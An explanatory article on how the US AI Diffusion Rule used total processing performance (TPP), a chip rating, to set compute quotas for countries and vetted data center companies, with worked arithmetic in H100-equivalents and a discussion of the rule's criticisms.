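# Total processing performance as the unit of country compute quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

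## How a chip rating became a unit for quotas

Total processing performance (TPP) is a US government rating for computer chips. It is the most arithmetic a chip could theoretically do in one second, weighted by the length of the numbers involved. At first, the government used the rating only to determine which chips sellers could export freely and which required permission. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also limited the combined TPP of all the advanced chips going to a country or a company. Most countries faced such a limit.

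The government never enforced those limits, but it has kept writing rules in summed TPP, most recently in November 2026. So even though most of the original rule is gone, it still matters whether a sum of chip ratings is a good measure of computing capacity.

### Export controls and licenses

An export control requires government permission to sell certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. BIS began to control advanced AI chips in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls also cover chips that foreign plants make with American technology, including the AI chips that plants in Taiwan make for Nvidia and its American rivals.

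A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS for a license, which permits a particular transaction. A license exception lets the company ship without applying if the deal meets conditions set out in the regulations, such as a certificate from the buyer or a ceiling on quantity. When the company does have to apply, the regulations usually state how BIS will review the application. A presumption of approval means BIS expects to grant the license unless it finds a reason against the deal, while a presumption of denial means it expects to refuse unless the applicant shows why the deal should go ahead. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way.

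Under the AI Diffusion Rule, license applications for most countries had a presumption of approval until the chips licensed to a country reached its limit. After that, BIS would refuse them. BIS needed a unit to track each country's total, and it chose total processing performance (TPP).

The main dates are these:

- January 2025: BIS publishes the rule and gives companies until May 15 to comply.
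- May 2025: two days before that deadline, BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's alert to its clients.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under a cap that Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes in aggregate TPP.
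- November 2026: BIS repeals most of the rule and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, starts to require a license for chips bound for data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

### Calculating TPP

The name dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry for advanced AI chips in the US control list. That entry has the number 3A090, and its technical notes define the rating:

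TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks spend most of their time on this step. The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their datasheets. Manufacturers therefore normally publish 2 × MacTOPS, under the name TOPS or teraFLOPS, and anyone with a datasheet can calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying that figure by the bit length. The rule also counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations when measuring the computation used to train an AI model, so one can compare chip ratings with training runs without converting anything.

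Bit length is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number it works on. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, describes the common formats, which use 4, 8 or 16 bits. Shorter numbers let a chip calculate faster but typically cause more errors. A chip that supports several formats has a TPP for each, and the highest counts.

The definition also specifies which operations count, because chipmakers advertise two figures. TPP uses the dense figure, which includes only the operations the hardware performs. The sparse figure assumes that many of the numbers in the network are zero and that the chip can skip them, but it includes the skipped operations anyway. For Nvidia's AI chips, the sparse figure is usually double the dense one. *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), a blog post by the chipmaker Qualcomm, calls dense operations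 the true performance of the hardware and warns that sparsity tends to make networks less accurate and takes extra effort in training. Qualcomm usually quotes dense figures, so it isn't neutral. Still, the dense figure suits a regulator better because it doesn't depend on whether a buyer's software can exploit the zeros.

Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, makes a good worked example. Its dense peak is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

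- at 16 bits, 989 × 16 = 15,824
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 rates about 15,800 at both 16-bit and 8-bit, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed and the product hardly changes. The formula includes bit length because, without it, the same H100 would look twice as powerful when rated by its 8-bit speed, and a limit on operations per second would mean different things for different formats. Some newer chips with 4-bit formats depart from this pattern, which raises their ratings. The H100 figures here are for the fastest version; Nvidia also sold a plug-in card under the same name that rates only about 12,100.

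TPP does not account for memory or the speed at which chips exchange data. According to IFP, Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as its predecessor, the H100, but more and faster memory. The two chips therefore have the same TPP, yet the H200 is better at inference (running a model after training) because the speed of moving data from memory usually limits inference more than the speed of arithmetic does.

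### A test for one chip

Until 2025, BIS used the rating to classify chips individually. The most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, includes any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The density test guards against makers avoiding the control by splitting one strong chip into several small ones that each fall below 4,800. The later quotas applied to these controlled chips and to the boards and computers that contain them.

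The 4,800 threshold dates from the first controls of October 2022, before the rating had its present name. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip in AI data centers, was just above it with a rating of 4,992 (312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, multiplied by 16). At that time, the control applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with slower links, and sold it to China legally. The 2023 rewrite dropped the condition on link speed and classified chips by TPP and density. IFP puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which matches the lower figure of 1,600; the H100's rating is about 3.3 times the 4,800 figure.

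BIS designed TPP to sort chips into those above and below a cutoff. For that purpose, the rating only has to put chips in roughly the right order near the cutoff, and a ten percent error makes no difference for a chip that exceeds it by a factor of three. Adding ratings up for a quota is more demanding, because the sum makes sense only if a chip with twice the TPP is worth twice as much to its buyer, all the way up the scale.

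### Why BIS began to count

BIS added quotas because it was addressing a new danger. Its earlier controls rested on a finding that military and intelligence services in countries such as China could use even small quantities of advanced chips. If a handful of chips is dangerous, the right number to allow is close to zero, so a test for each chip is enough and a quota has no purpose. The AI Diffusion Rule covered sales everywhere else. There, BIS feared that someone outside the United States and its close allies might gather enough chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). BIS called controls on large clusters "a logical extension" of its earlier controls.

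BIS argued that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips working together. It called the number of operations used in training "a reasonable proxy" for how well the resulting model performs, though it allowed that better measures might emerge. Leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and were still multiplying it every year. By this reasoning, a government that controls where large numbers of chips accumulate can also influence where frontier models are developed. A university that buys a few hundred chips is harmless on this view, and BIS wanted orders of that size to go through without a license.

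Smuggling was another reason for BIS to count the computing power each country received. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not import directly. Limiting what a country can receive also limits what can be smuggled out of it. The limits applied only to hardware, and the rule placed no new restrictions on people abroad who use advanced models over the internet.

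This argument is about clusters, but the quota applied to all the chips licensed to a country, whoever bought them. Fifty thousand H100s in one building can train a model that the same chips, split among two hundred owners, each with a separate server room, could not easily train. The quota therefore capped the size of any single cluster built from licensed chips, which is presumably what BIS wanted, but it also counted chips that would never have worked together.

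BIS told license applicants to calculate the total for each item by "adding the TPP for each integrated circuit", and to file a separate application for each country that had a limit. A server with eight H100s comes to roughly 127,000 TPP, and a hundred such servers to about 12.7 million. Chips outside the controlled class add nothing to the total, so the H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the thresholds, would have counted as zero.

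According to Morrison Foerster, BIS set the quotas in TPP rather than in number of chips because individual chips differ too much in computing power. A chip count would have been easier to follow, but one H100 has the TPP of a little more than three A100s, so a quota of 50,000 chips would have allowed a country that bought H100s about three times the computing power of one that bought A100s. Every new generation of chips would have further increased the computing power a country could buy under the same quota. Under a TPP quota, a country that buys more powerful chips can buy fewer of them.

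### The H100 as a yardstick

Figures in the hundreds of millions of TPP mean little to most people, and the White House explained the rule in numbers of chips when it came out. Its fact sheet said that orders of "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" would need no license, and it gave limits of 50,000 GPUs per country and 320,000 for a vetted company. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work.) The fact sheet didn't say which GPU it was counting, but this can be worked out from the numbers in the rule.

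The rule's highest limit for a vetted company is 5,064,000,000 TPP, which the White House counts as 320,000 chips. That is exactly 15,825 TPP per chip, one point away from the H100's 16-bit rating. At that rate, the lowest company limit, 633,000,000 TPP, equals exactly 40,000 chips, and every limit in between is also a multiple of 10,000 chips. The other figures in the rule fit nearly as well, allowing for rounding.

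| Figure in the rule | TPP | Divided by 15,825 | White House count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest limit for a vetted company (2027) | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Lowest limit for a vetted company (early 2025) | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | none given |
| Limit for a country | 790,000,000 | 49,921 | 50,000 |
| Reporting threshold for buyers in allied countries | 253,000,000 | 15,987 | none given |
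| Yearly ceiling on small orders without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | roughly 1,700 |
| Reporting threshold for small orders | 3,200,000 | 202 | none given |

Officials probably started with round numbers of H100s, multiplied them by 15,825, and in some cases rounded the result. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but the match is too close to be chance.

An H100-equivalent is 15,825 TPP, whatever chips supply it. A hundred A100s have a combined TPP of 499,200, or about 32 H100-equivalents. The conversion makes the rule's figures easier to picture, but it has every weakness of the rating. Two collections of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents have the same peak arithmetic performance, but they may not be equally useful.

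### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to export controlled chips to any destination, then relaxed that requirement to very different degrees for separate groups of countries. The press often called these groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

The most favored group consisted of 18 countries and territories besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted, and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Buyers there could receive controlled chips under a license exception, with no national limit, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.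 The buyer and its ultimate parent company also had to be headquartered in the group, so a German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify.

The AI Diffusion Rule changed nothing for the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which include China and Russia, or for Macau, which the chip rules treat the same way. A presumption of denial already applied to these destinations, so there was no quota to calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated a requirement from November 2023 that a company headquartered in one of these places, or with an ultimate parent there, obtain a license wherever it takes delivery.

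All the remaining countries, well over a hundred, fell in between. They included India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, Israel and Poland, a NATO member. A buyer there could place a small order under a license exception, and a data center company that passed vetting could receive its own allowance. Everyone else needed an ordinary license, which counted against each country's allocation of 790 million TPP.

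## The limit for each country: 790 million TPP

The country allocation comes from one paragraph of the export regulations, § 742.6(b)(10)(iii). It governs how BIS reviews each new license application for controlled chips, and the outcome depends on how much TPP BIS has already licensed to the destination country. It does not make it illegal for a country to hold more than 790 million TPP. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how the agency would have settled the unclear points.

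### From purchase order to license

The exporter entered the order's total TPP in block 22(j) of the electronic application for each country. An order for 1,000 servers with eight H100s each would have totaled 126.6 million TPP, about a sixth of a country's allocation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked for a purchase order or an equally firm contract. The contract could depend on getting the license, but it had to cover real goods, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it. Most licenses would expire after a year. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, describes the quota as first come, first served. These conditions suit such a quota because, without them, a distributor could have applied for a country's whole allocation in January 2025 and looked for customers afterwards.

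Once a country had reached 790 million TPP, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial". On paper this was stricter than the presumption of denial for China, which applicants could try to rebut. The practical difference may have been small, because BIS invited applicants who wanted to exceed a country's limit to say so and to name officials in the foreign government with whom it could discuss an increase.

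The buyer's home country also mattered. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, companies headquartered in a listed ally kept the presumption of approval, and only the remaining applications depended on the quota. On that reading, a Dutch company could still get licenses for a data center in Poland after Poland had reached its limit, while a Polish company could not. The Dutch company's earlier licenses would also have counted toward Poland's limit, because BIS planned to add up everything licensed to a destination. BIS may well have meant to favor allied companies, but probably not at the host country's expense. The wording on allocations, taken alone, covers any shipment to Poland, so BIS could also have argued that the limit applied to the Dutch company too.

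### What stayed outside the total

BIS counted only chips supplied under a license toward the total. That left out small orders under the LPP exception, chips that a factory or warehouse held only until they went to the final customer, and controlled chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the most powerful gaming cards. Chips supplied before 2025 didn't count either.

Vetted data center companies had their own limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page with answers to common questions, gives the example of a company that first has ordinary licenses and later becomes a National Validated End User (NVEU). Its chips count against the host country's total until it is approved. It then has its own allocation, and its new purchases no longer affect the country's total. BIS did not explain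 whether chips the company had already bought would be subtracted from that total.

### Doubling the limit, and the dashboard

BIS could up to double a country's limit, to 1.58 billion TPP, if its government gave assurances that it would protect advanced chips in line with US security interests. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a broader agreement in which the government would also align its clean energy efforts with those of the United States. BIS would then add the country to a published list, which was empty in the January 2025 rule except for its heading.

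A government could not negotiate anything beyond that. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) note in *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, that the rule gave a country subject to the limit no path to becoming a listed ally.

BIS promised to publish a "Country Allocation Dashboard" showing each country's allocation beside the TPP licensed to date, so that exporters could see how much was left. The page lists its last update as January 15, 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Exports to many of the countries under the limit did not yet need licenses then, so there was little to record. In normal operation, a total close to the limit would have given other buyers in the country a reason to hurry, because a large chip order can take months to negotiate.

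### Three orders in an invented country

A hypothetical country, Arvenia, has no licensed chips yet and no security agreement with the United States. Three Arvenian buyers there, none of them validated, order H100s in eight-chip servers.

| Order | H100s | TPP | Running total | Left under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom company, autumn 2025 | 16,000 | 253,200,000 | 253,200,000 | 536,800,000 |
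| Research institute, spring 2026 | 25,000 | 395,625,000 | 648,825,000 | 141,175,000 |
| Cloud start-up, autumn 2026 | 10,000 | 158,250,000 | 807,075,000 | 17,075,000 over |

BIS would presumably approve the applications from the telecom company and the research institute, but the start-up's full order would push Arvenia past its allocation. Since BIS presumed approval only "up to" 790 million TPP, the start-up would probably have to shrink its order. It could buy 1,115 servers, or 8,920 chips, which would leave 16,000 TPP of Arvenia's allocation, enough for a single H100. From then until the end of 2027, BIS would refuse ordinary licenses to Arvenian companies. BIS set no allocation for 2028 and planned to review the matter each year.

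Had Arvenia's government obtained the full doubling, the start-up's whole order would have fit, with 773 million TPP to spare.

### Problems in the accounting

Whether the start-up gets all its chips depends on which passage of the rule is applied. In the regulation itself, BIS counts cumulatively from 2025. In the preamble, the explanatory text printed ahead of the regulation, BIS describes adding up what it has licensed "in a given calendar year". Arvenia's two orders in 2026 total about 554 million TPP, so the start-up would get all its chips under a calendar-year count. That method would allow a country 2.37 billion TPP over three years. The calendar-year wording is almost certainly a slip, since the regulation is the binding text and elsewhere in the preamble BIS gives 790 million TPP as the maximum for the whole period. Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second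 tier’* (2025), from the Polish public broadcaster, also wrongly presents the limit as annual.

BIS was inconsistent about the starting date as well. The preamble counted from January 13, 2025, when the rule took effect, and the BIS website from January 1. The four months before the May 15 compliance date matter more than this twelve-day difference, because an exporter could still ship to Poland without a license during that time. BIS wrote that exports would count from the day the rule took effect, but adding up licenses would leave out those shipments. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed licenses, as CSIS notes, so their countries' totals could start growing at once.

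A larger difficulty is that BIS called the 790 million TPP an "installed base", which normally means the hardware in place at a given time, but proposed to count the TPP it licensed for export. The total therefore leaves out chips already in place from 2024 and includes licensed chips that never arrive. Suppose Arvenia's telecom company takes delivery of only half its order before the license expires. BIS has then licensed 126.6 million TPP that never reached the country, and the rule has no procedure for returning it to the country's quota. If BIS keeps counting it, the start-up can't complete its order, although the country's actual hardware would stay well under the limit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, another law firm's summary, describes the limit in terms of chips exported. Counting exports would have avoided the problem,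 but the regulation doesn't work that way.

BIS wrote in the preamble that chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". It repeated this in the regulation for validated companies but not for countries. It also gave no method for finding out about such events. Validated companies had to report their chip inventories twice a year. The rule did not require this of buyers with ordinary licenses, though BIS could perhaps have added the requirement to each license.

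Resale is probably on the list to prevent double counting. Selling controlled chips to another company in the same country needed its own license, so the same chips would have entered the total twice unless BIS removed the original entry. Including loss could undermine BIS's aim of limiting smuggling, because an owner who had resold chips to China could report them as lost. If BIS accepted the report, the country would regain room under its limit for replacements.

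Errors in counting TPP would have mattered little for a country far below the 790 million limit. Near the limit, an error the size of one large order would have changed who got chips, so the count had to be exact there.

### The same limit for India and Malta

BIS called these amounts "uniform default country allocations". It explained the allocations for vetted companies by saying it had studied how large a cluster the biggest AI models need. It published no explanation of how it arrived at 790 million TPP or why every country gets the same amount.

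The allocations look odd relative to population. India's is about one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 people, and Malta's is one for every 11. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 European Union members under the limit, including Malta. Because the limit applies to each country separately, these countries could together receive 13.4 billion TPP, 17 times India's allocation, though they have less than a tenth of its population.

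Whether the uniform limit is a flaw depends on its purpose. BIS was worried about clusters large enough to train frontier models, and a cluster is equally capable in Malta and in India, so a limit that ignores population makes sense for that purpose. But the White House also wanted the limit to ensure that foreign governments, healthcare providers and other local businesses could get American technology, and India has far more hospitals and businesses than Malta. BIS tried to serve both purposes with one limit. A limit high enough for all the ordinary uses in a large country will be too high to prevent a big cluster in a small one.

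### Which countries would have reached it

The limit was probably higher than anything most countries would have bought. CSIS puts the price of a full allocation of H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. Poland's government complained loudly, but Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, said that Poland was using less than 10 percent of the new limit, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). That is fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, and because chips supplied before 2025 didn't count, Poland would still have had its whole allocation to use. Poland was also setting up an AI Fund of 4.5 billion zloty, or about $1.1 billion, much of it EU money that was not only for AI. Even if the government had spent the entire fund on H100s, Poland would have stayed just under the limit.

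Plans for new data centers suggest which countries the limit would have constrained. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a full allocation would need about 70 megawatts. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS expected Malaysia to have about 3,500 megawatts of data center capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the most advanced Nvidia chips. That portion alone is about 25 times what the allocation could fill. CSIS ranked Malaysia as the hardest-hit country, followed by India, which had about 3,000 megawatts planned. One new campus in Indonesia could grow to 500 megawatts, and a developer proposed a 4,750-megawatt site in Brazil.

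Developers don't build everything they announce, and much of the planned capacity would have gone to vetted American cloud companies, whose chips did not count toward the limit. Still, the gap is so wide for Malaysia and India that both would very likely have reached the limit before the end of 2027, and Indonesia and Brazil might have too. By CSIS's count, only four countries subject to the limit had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI data center capacity planned.

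The limits seemed to Goujon and colleagues to be aimed at the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular. The two countries' confirmed projects up to 2027 were fairly small, with about 400 megawatts planned by the main Emirati developer, but they had the money to expand quickly. After the US government dropped the rule, the Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027, according to ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. Counted in chips, each year's purchase would be ten times the limit for all three years.

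### Complaints and the case for the defense

The Polish government objected mostly to being ranked below the listed allies. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister for digital affairs, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington had failed to recognize Poland as a loyal ally, according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report by the Polish news agency PAP. His ministry complained that nobody had consulted it. The division within Europe made things worse. Ten EU members were listed allies, but *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, notes that every country admitted to the EU since 2004 fell under the limit. Members of the European Parliament argued that this split the single market, since a company's access to chips would depend on which member state it was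 in.

Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) quotes Standerski as saying that it was hard to plan public purchases that take several years when the limit ran to 2027 and an incoming administration might change the whole system. Even a country that uses a tenth of its allocation has this problem, because a government deciding on a data center in 2025 wants to know whether it can expand it in 2029. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reports that the new administration agreed to take comments on the limits until mid-May.

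CSIS notes that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen, and suggests that India's history of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality counted against them. BIS gave its general criteria for choosing the listed allies but did not explain individual cases.

Defenders of the rule could answer that the country limit applied only to buyers who had not gone through vetting. An Indian company that needed more chips could apply to become an NVEU, whose allocation would rise to more than six times the country limit. American cloud companies could build in India under their own limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that US companies could still make large investments in most of the world without a license each time. BIS wrote that the country allocations would encourage companies to qualify for validated status. On this view, the limit was meant to be tight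 for large buyers, and a bigger allocation for bigger countries would have weakened the incentive to qualify.

This is a good answer to the charge that India or Malaysia would have run out of computing power, but a weaker one to the question of who would have owned it. Companies seeking NVEU status needed approval from four US departments and had to remove Chinese equipment from their supply chains, and CSIS expected the delays to hurt them. A developer that has borrowed billions for a data center must repay the loans whether or not it has chips. CSIS thought many would give up and lease their space to American companies that already had approval. Malaysia would then have the chips, but foreign companies would own them, which is what governments with national AI plans were trying to avoid.

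CSIS also rejected the argument that the limit affected only a handful of countries. It argued that telling a country it was never going to win the race is very different from telling it that it may not try. It proposed a separate class for countries with large data center plans, which would get higher allocations and faster vetting in return for stricter enforcement of export controls. That would have addressed the mismatch in size, at least for the few countries likely to use up 790 million TPP.

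## The limits for each company: fixed amounts and shares

Vetted data center companies had separate limits, set either as a fixed amount of TPP or as a share of the company's total. A National Validated End User (NVEU) could own up to a fixed amount of TPP in each country where BIS had approved it. A Universal Validated End User (UVEU) could build anywhere except the arms-embargoed destinations, as long as it kept most of its TPP in the United States and the listed allies.

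Companies from any country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for NVEU status, but only those based in the United States or a listed ally could become UVEUs. The company that owned the chips applied, and any other company that ran them needed the same status. Both types of company had to match the requirements of FedRAMP High, a security standard for US government data, and pass a yearly outside audit. They also had to vet their staff and protect their sites with guards or intrusion alarms.

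### A fixed amount in each country

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the NVEU limits in a table that rises every quarter until the start of 2027.

| Period | Limit per company per country (TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
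| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the most a company could have in one country at that time, including everything it had installed there earlier. A company with 60,000 H100s in Malaysia in the spring of 2025 could add up to 20,000 more that summer. A company first approved in late 2026 could install up to 270,000 right away. Adding the rows together, as if they were yearly or quarterly purchases, would give 1.38 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the real maximum.

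The limit grows by 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that. Each 50,000 increase is slightly more than a country's whole three-year allocation. BIS chose the amounts to keep the limit about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected frontier models to need, and it set no amounts for 2028.

The NVEU limits do not cap a country's total. BIS wrote that several NVEUs could operate in one country, each with the full amount. If Arvenia, the invented country from the earlier example, had three NVEUs in 2027, they could own a total of 960,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 19 times Arvenia's own allocation, which its unvetted buyers could still use in full. A single company could also be approved in several countries and build up to the limit in each.

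This design addresses BIS's worry about large clusters better than the country allocation does, because it limits what one owner can assemble in one place. A customer could still, in principle, have rented from two NVEUs at once and used more computing power than either was allowed to own. BIS would have had a chance to notice, because NVEUs had to list their customers in their applications and twice-yearly reports.

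The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the total mainly through its power to approve or refuse each company. An applicant had to show that it could verify that its chips stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested ping times as one method, because the time a signal takes to reach nearby secure servers and return gives a rough idea of where a chip is. In its conditions for vetted companies, BIS also made NVEU status for companies from countries with an allocation depend on an arrangement between their government and the US government, though elsewhere in the regulation it wrote only that it "may" seek such assurances. If either government later withdrew from an arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status, which created a risk for lenders financing a data center.

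### A share of the company's total

UVEUs had no fixed amount. BIS added up the TPP of all the controlled chips that the company owned, together with those of its parent companies and subsidiaries, and limited where that total could be:

- at most 25 percent outside the United States and the listed allies
- at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group
- for companies based in the United States, at least 50 percent at home

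Suppose an American cloud company owns one million H100-equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can place up to 250,000 in countries that have an allocation, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. That 70,000 is 1.4 times what all unvetted buyers in such a country could together license in three years.

If the company puts 70,000 chips each in India, Malaysia and Brazil, it has 40,000 left for all the other countries with allocations combined. It can then place up to 250,000 in the listed allies. A Japanese company of the same size would face the 25 and 7 percent limits but no home minimum, so it could keep most of its chips in the United States.

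The limits apply to the total after each purchase, so a company at a limit can expand there only by adding several times as much computing power elsewhere. To go from 70,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents in India, the company needs a worldwide total of about 1,143,000 (80,000 divided by 0.07), which means adding about 133,000 outside India. For each extra chip in a country at the 7 percent limit, a company must add about 13 equally powerful chips outside that country. At the 25 percent limit, it must add three in the United States or the listed allies.

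A company can also exceed its limits without buying anything. If it retires 100,000 H100-equivalents of old hardware in Texas, its total falls to 900,000 and its limit in each country falls to 63,000. It then has 7,000 too many in each of India, Malaysia and Brazil. BIS wrote that a company may not "transfer or install" more than its share, so it might have tolerated an excess that arose this way, but this is unclear. BIS specified that it would measure the 50 percent home minimum on the dates of the twice-yearly reports, but it gave no such dates for the other two shares.

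A UVEU needed only one authorization for all its countries, while an NVEU needed a new one for every country. BIS aimed to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days "as appropriate", but the matching paragraph on NVEUs has no such target. A UVEU had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data center and 60 days' notice before it moved chips between countries. BIS could respond by requiring a license.

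### How the two forms compare

For a given country, a fixed limit is often more generous than a share. The fixed limit is the same for every approved company, while a share depends on what the company already owns.

| Company's worldwide total (H100-equivalents) | UVEU limit in one country (7%) | UVEU limit in all countries with an allocation (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| 200,000 | 14,000 | 50,000 |
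| 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 250,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 350,000 | 1,250,000 |

An NVEU of any size could have up to 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country in early 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. A UVEU would need to own about 4.6 million worldwide before its 7 percent limit for one country reached 320,000. For a small company, 7 percent of its chips is fewer than the roughly 1,700 that an unvetted buyer could get each year without a license, so UVEU status would have been nearly useless to it outside the allied countries. It could have applied for NVEU status instead, which was also open to companies from listed allies.

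Over time, a share becomes more favorable to a company relative to a fixed amount. A fixed amount of TPP becomes more restrictive as chips improve and rivals' clusters grow, and the NVEU table compensates for this only until the start of 2027. A share needs no updating. If a UVEU replaced every chip it owned with one rated twice as high, its total TPP would double, as would the TPP it could place in each country, and the number of chips it could have there would stay the same.

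A share is also less sensitive than a fixed amount to errors in the rating. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) write in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a SemiAnalysis report, that an H100's highest sustained speed in matrix multiplication is more than 25 percent below its advertised peak. A company that reaches a limit of 5,064 million TPP therefore has considerably less real computing power than that. If the rating overstates every chip by the same proportion, the error cancels out in a share, because it inflates the company's foreign chips and its total equally.

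Setting the limit as a share of a company's TPP does not cancel out the differences between chips. A company could have used H200s for the 25 percent of its TPP allowed abroad and kept its H100s at home. Because the H200 runs models faster than the H100 at the same TPP, more than a quarter of the company's real capacity for that work would have been abroad. BIS could not have seen this from the TPP totals, but it could have from the chip types in the company's reports.

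Ken Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, attacked the share on other grounds. Glueck was an executive vice president at Oracle, a US cloud company. If Oracle added chips in the United States for video games or accounting software, he wrote, it would gain the right to put more chips abroad, although the two are unrelated. In his view, the danger from a given number of chips in a country doesn't depend on the company's business at home, so a limit that changes with that business can't measure the danger.

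He is right about clusters. A company with ten million H100-equivalents could have put 700,000 in one country, more than twice what BIS considered safe for an NVEU in 2027. But BIS also required vetted companies to get permission before training the largest controlled AI models outside the United States and the listed allies. A huge UVEU site in India would therefore mostly have run models or trained smaller ones. Its size would have mattered mainly if the company broke that rule or lost control of the chips.

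The share makes more sense as a way to influence where companies build. BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad, but it wanted most of the world's big clusters in places with a low risk of diversion. CSIS says that cloud companies go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that every new site abroad gives smugglers another opening. A fixed limit would eventually stop that expansion, while a share lets a company keep expanding abroad as long as it expands faster at home.

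### Who gained

Patel and colleagues called the result "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to their data, the major US cloud companies would have well over half their computing power in the United States for the next few years, and would be safely above the 75 percent required in the United States and the listed allies combined. More than ten American campuses of around a gigawatt each were due to open within two years, which would quickly increase the total computing power used to calculate the shares.

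The overall limits would hardly have affected those companies. A Malaysian or Indian competitor would have had to share its country's allocation with every other unvetted buyer or go through the NVEU process. It would have needed NVEU status even to build a large data center in an allied country. Patel and colleagues thought the rule might barely reduce total shipments of AI chips, but expected it to shift chips to large American companies or back to the United States. They expected the biggest specialist AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Abu Dhabi's G42, to avoid serious harm too, by expanding in allied countries and getting licenses elsewhere.

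Microsoft and Oracle did not fit the pattern. Patel and colleagues put Microsoft right at its limit because of its plans in Malaysia, and Oracle far over the limits. This helps explain why Oracle objected so fiercely, but it doesn't show that its objections were wrong.

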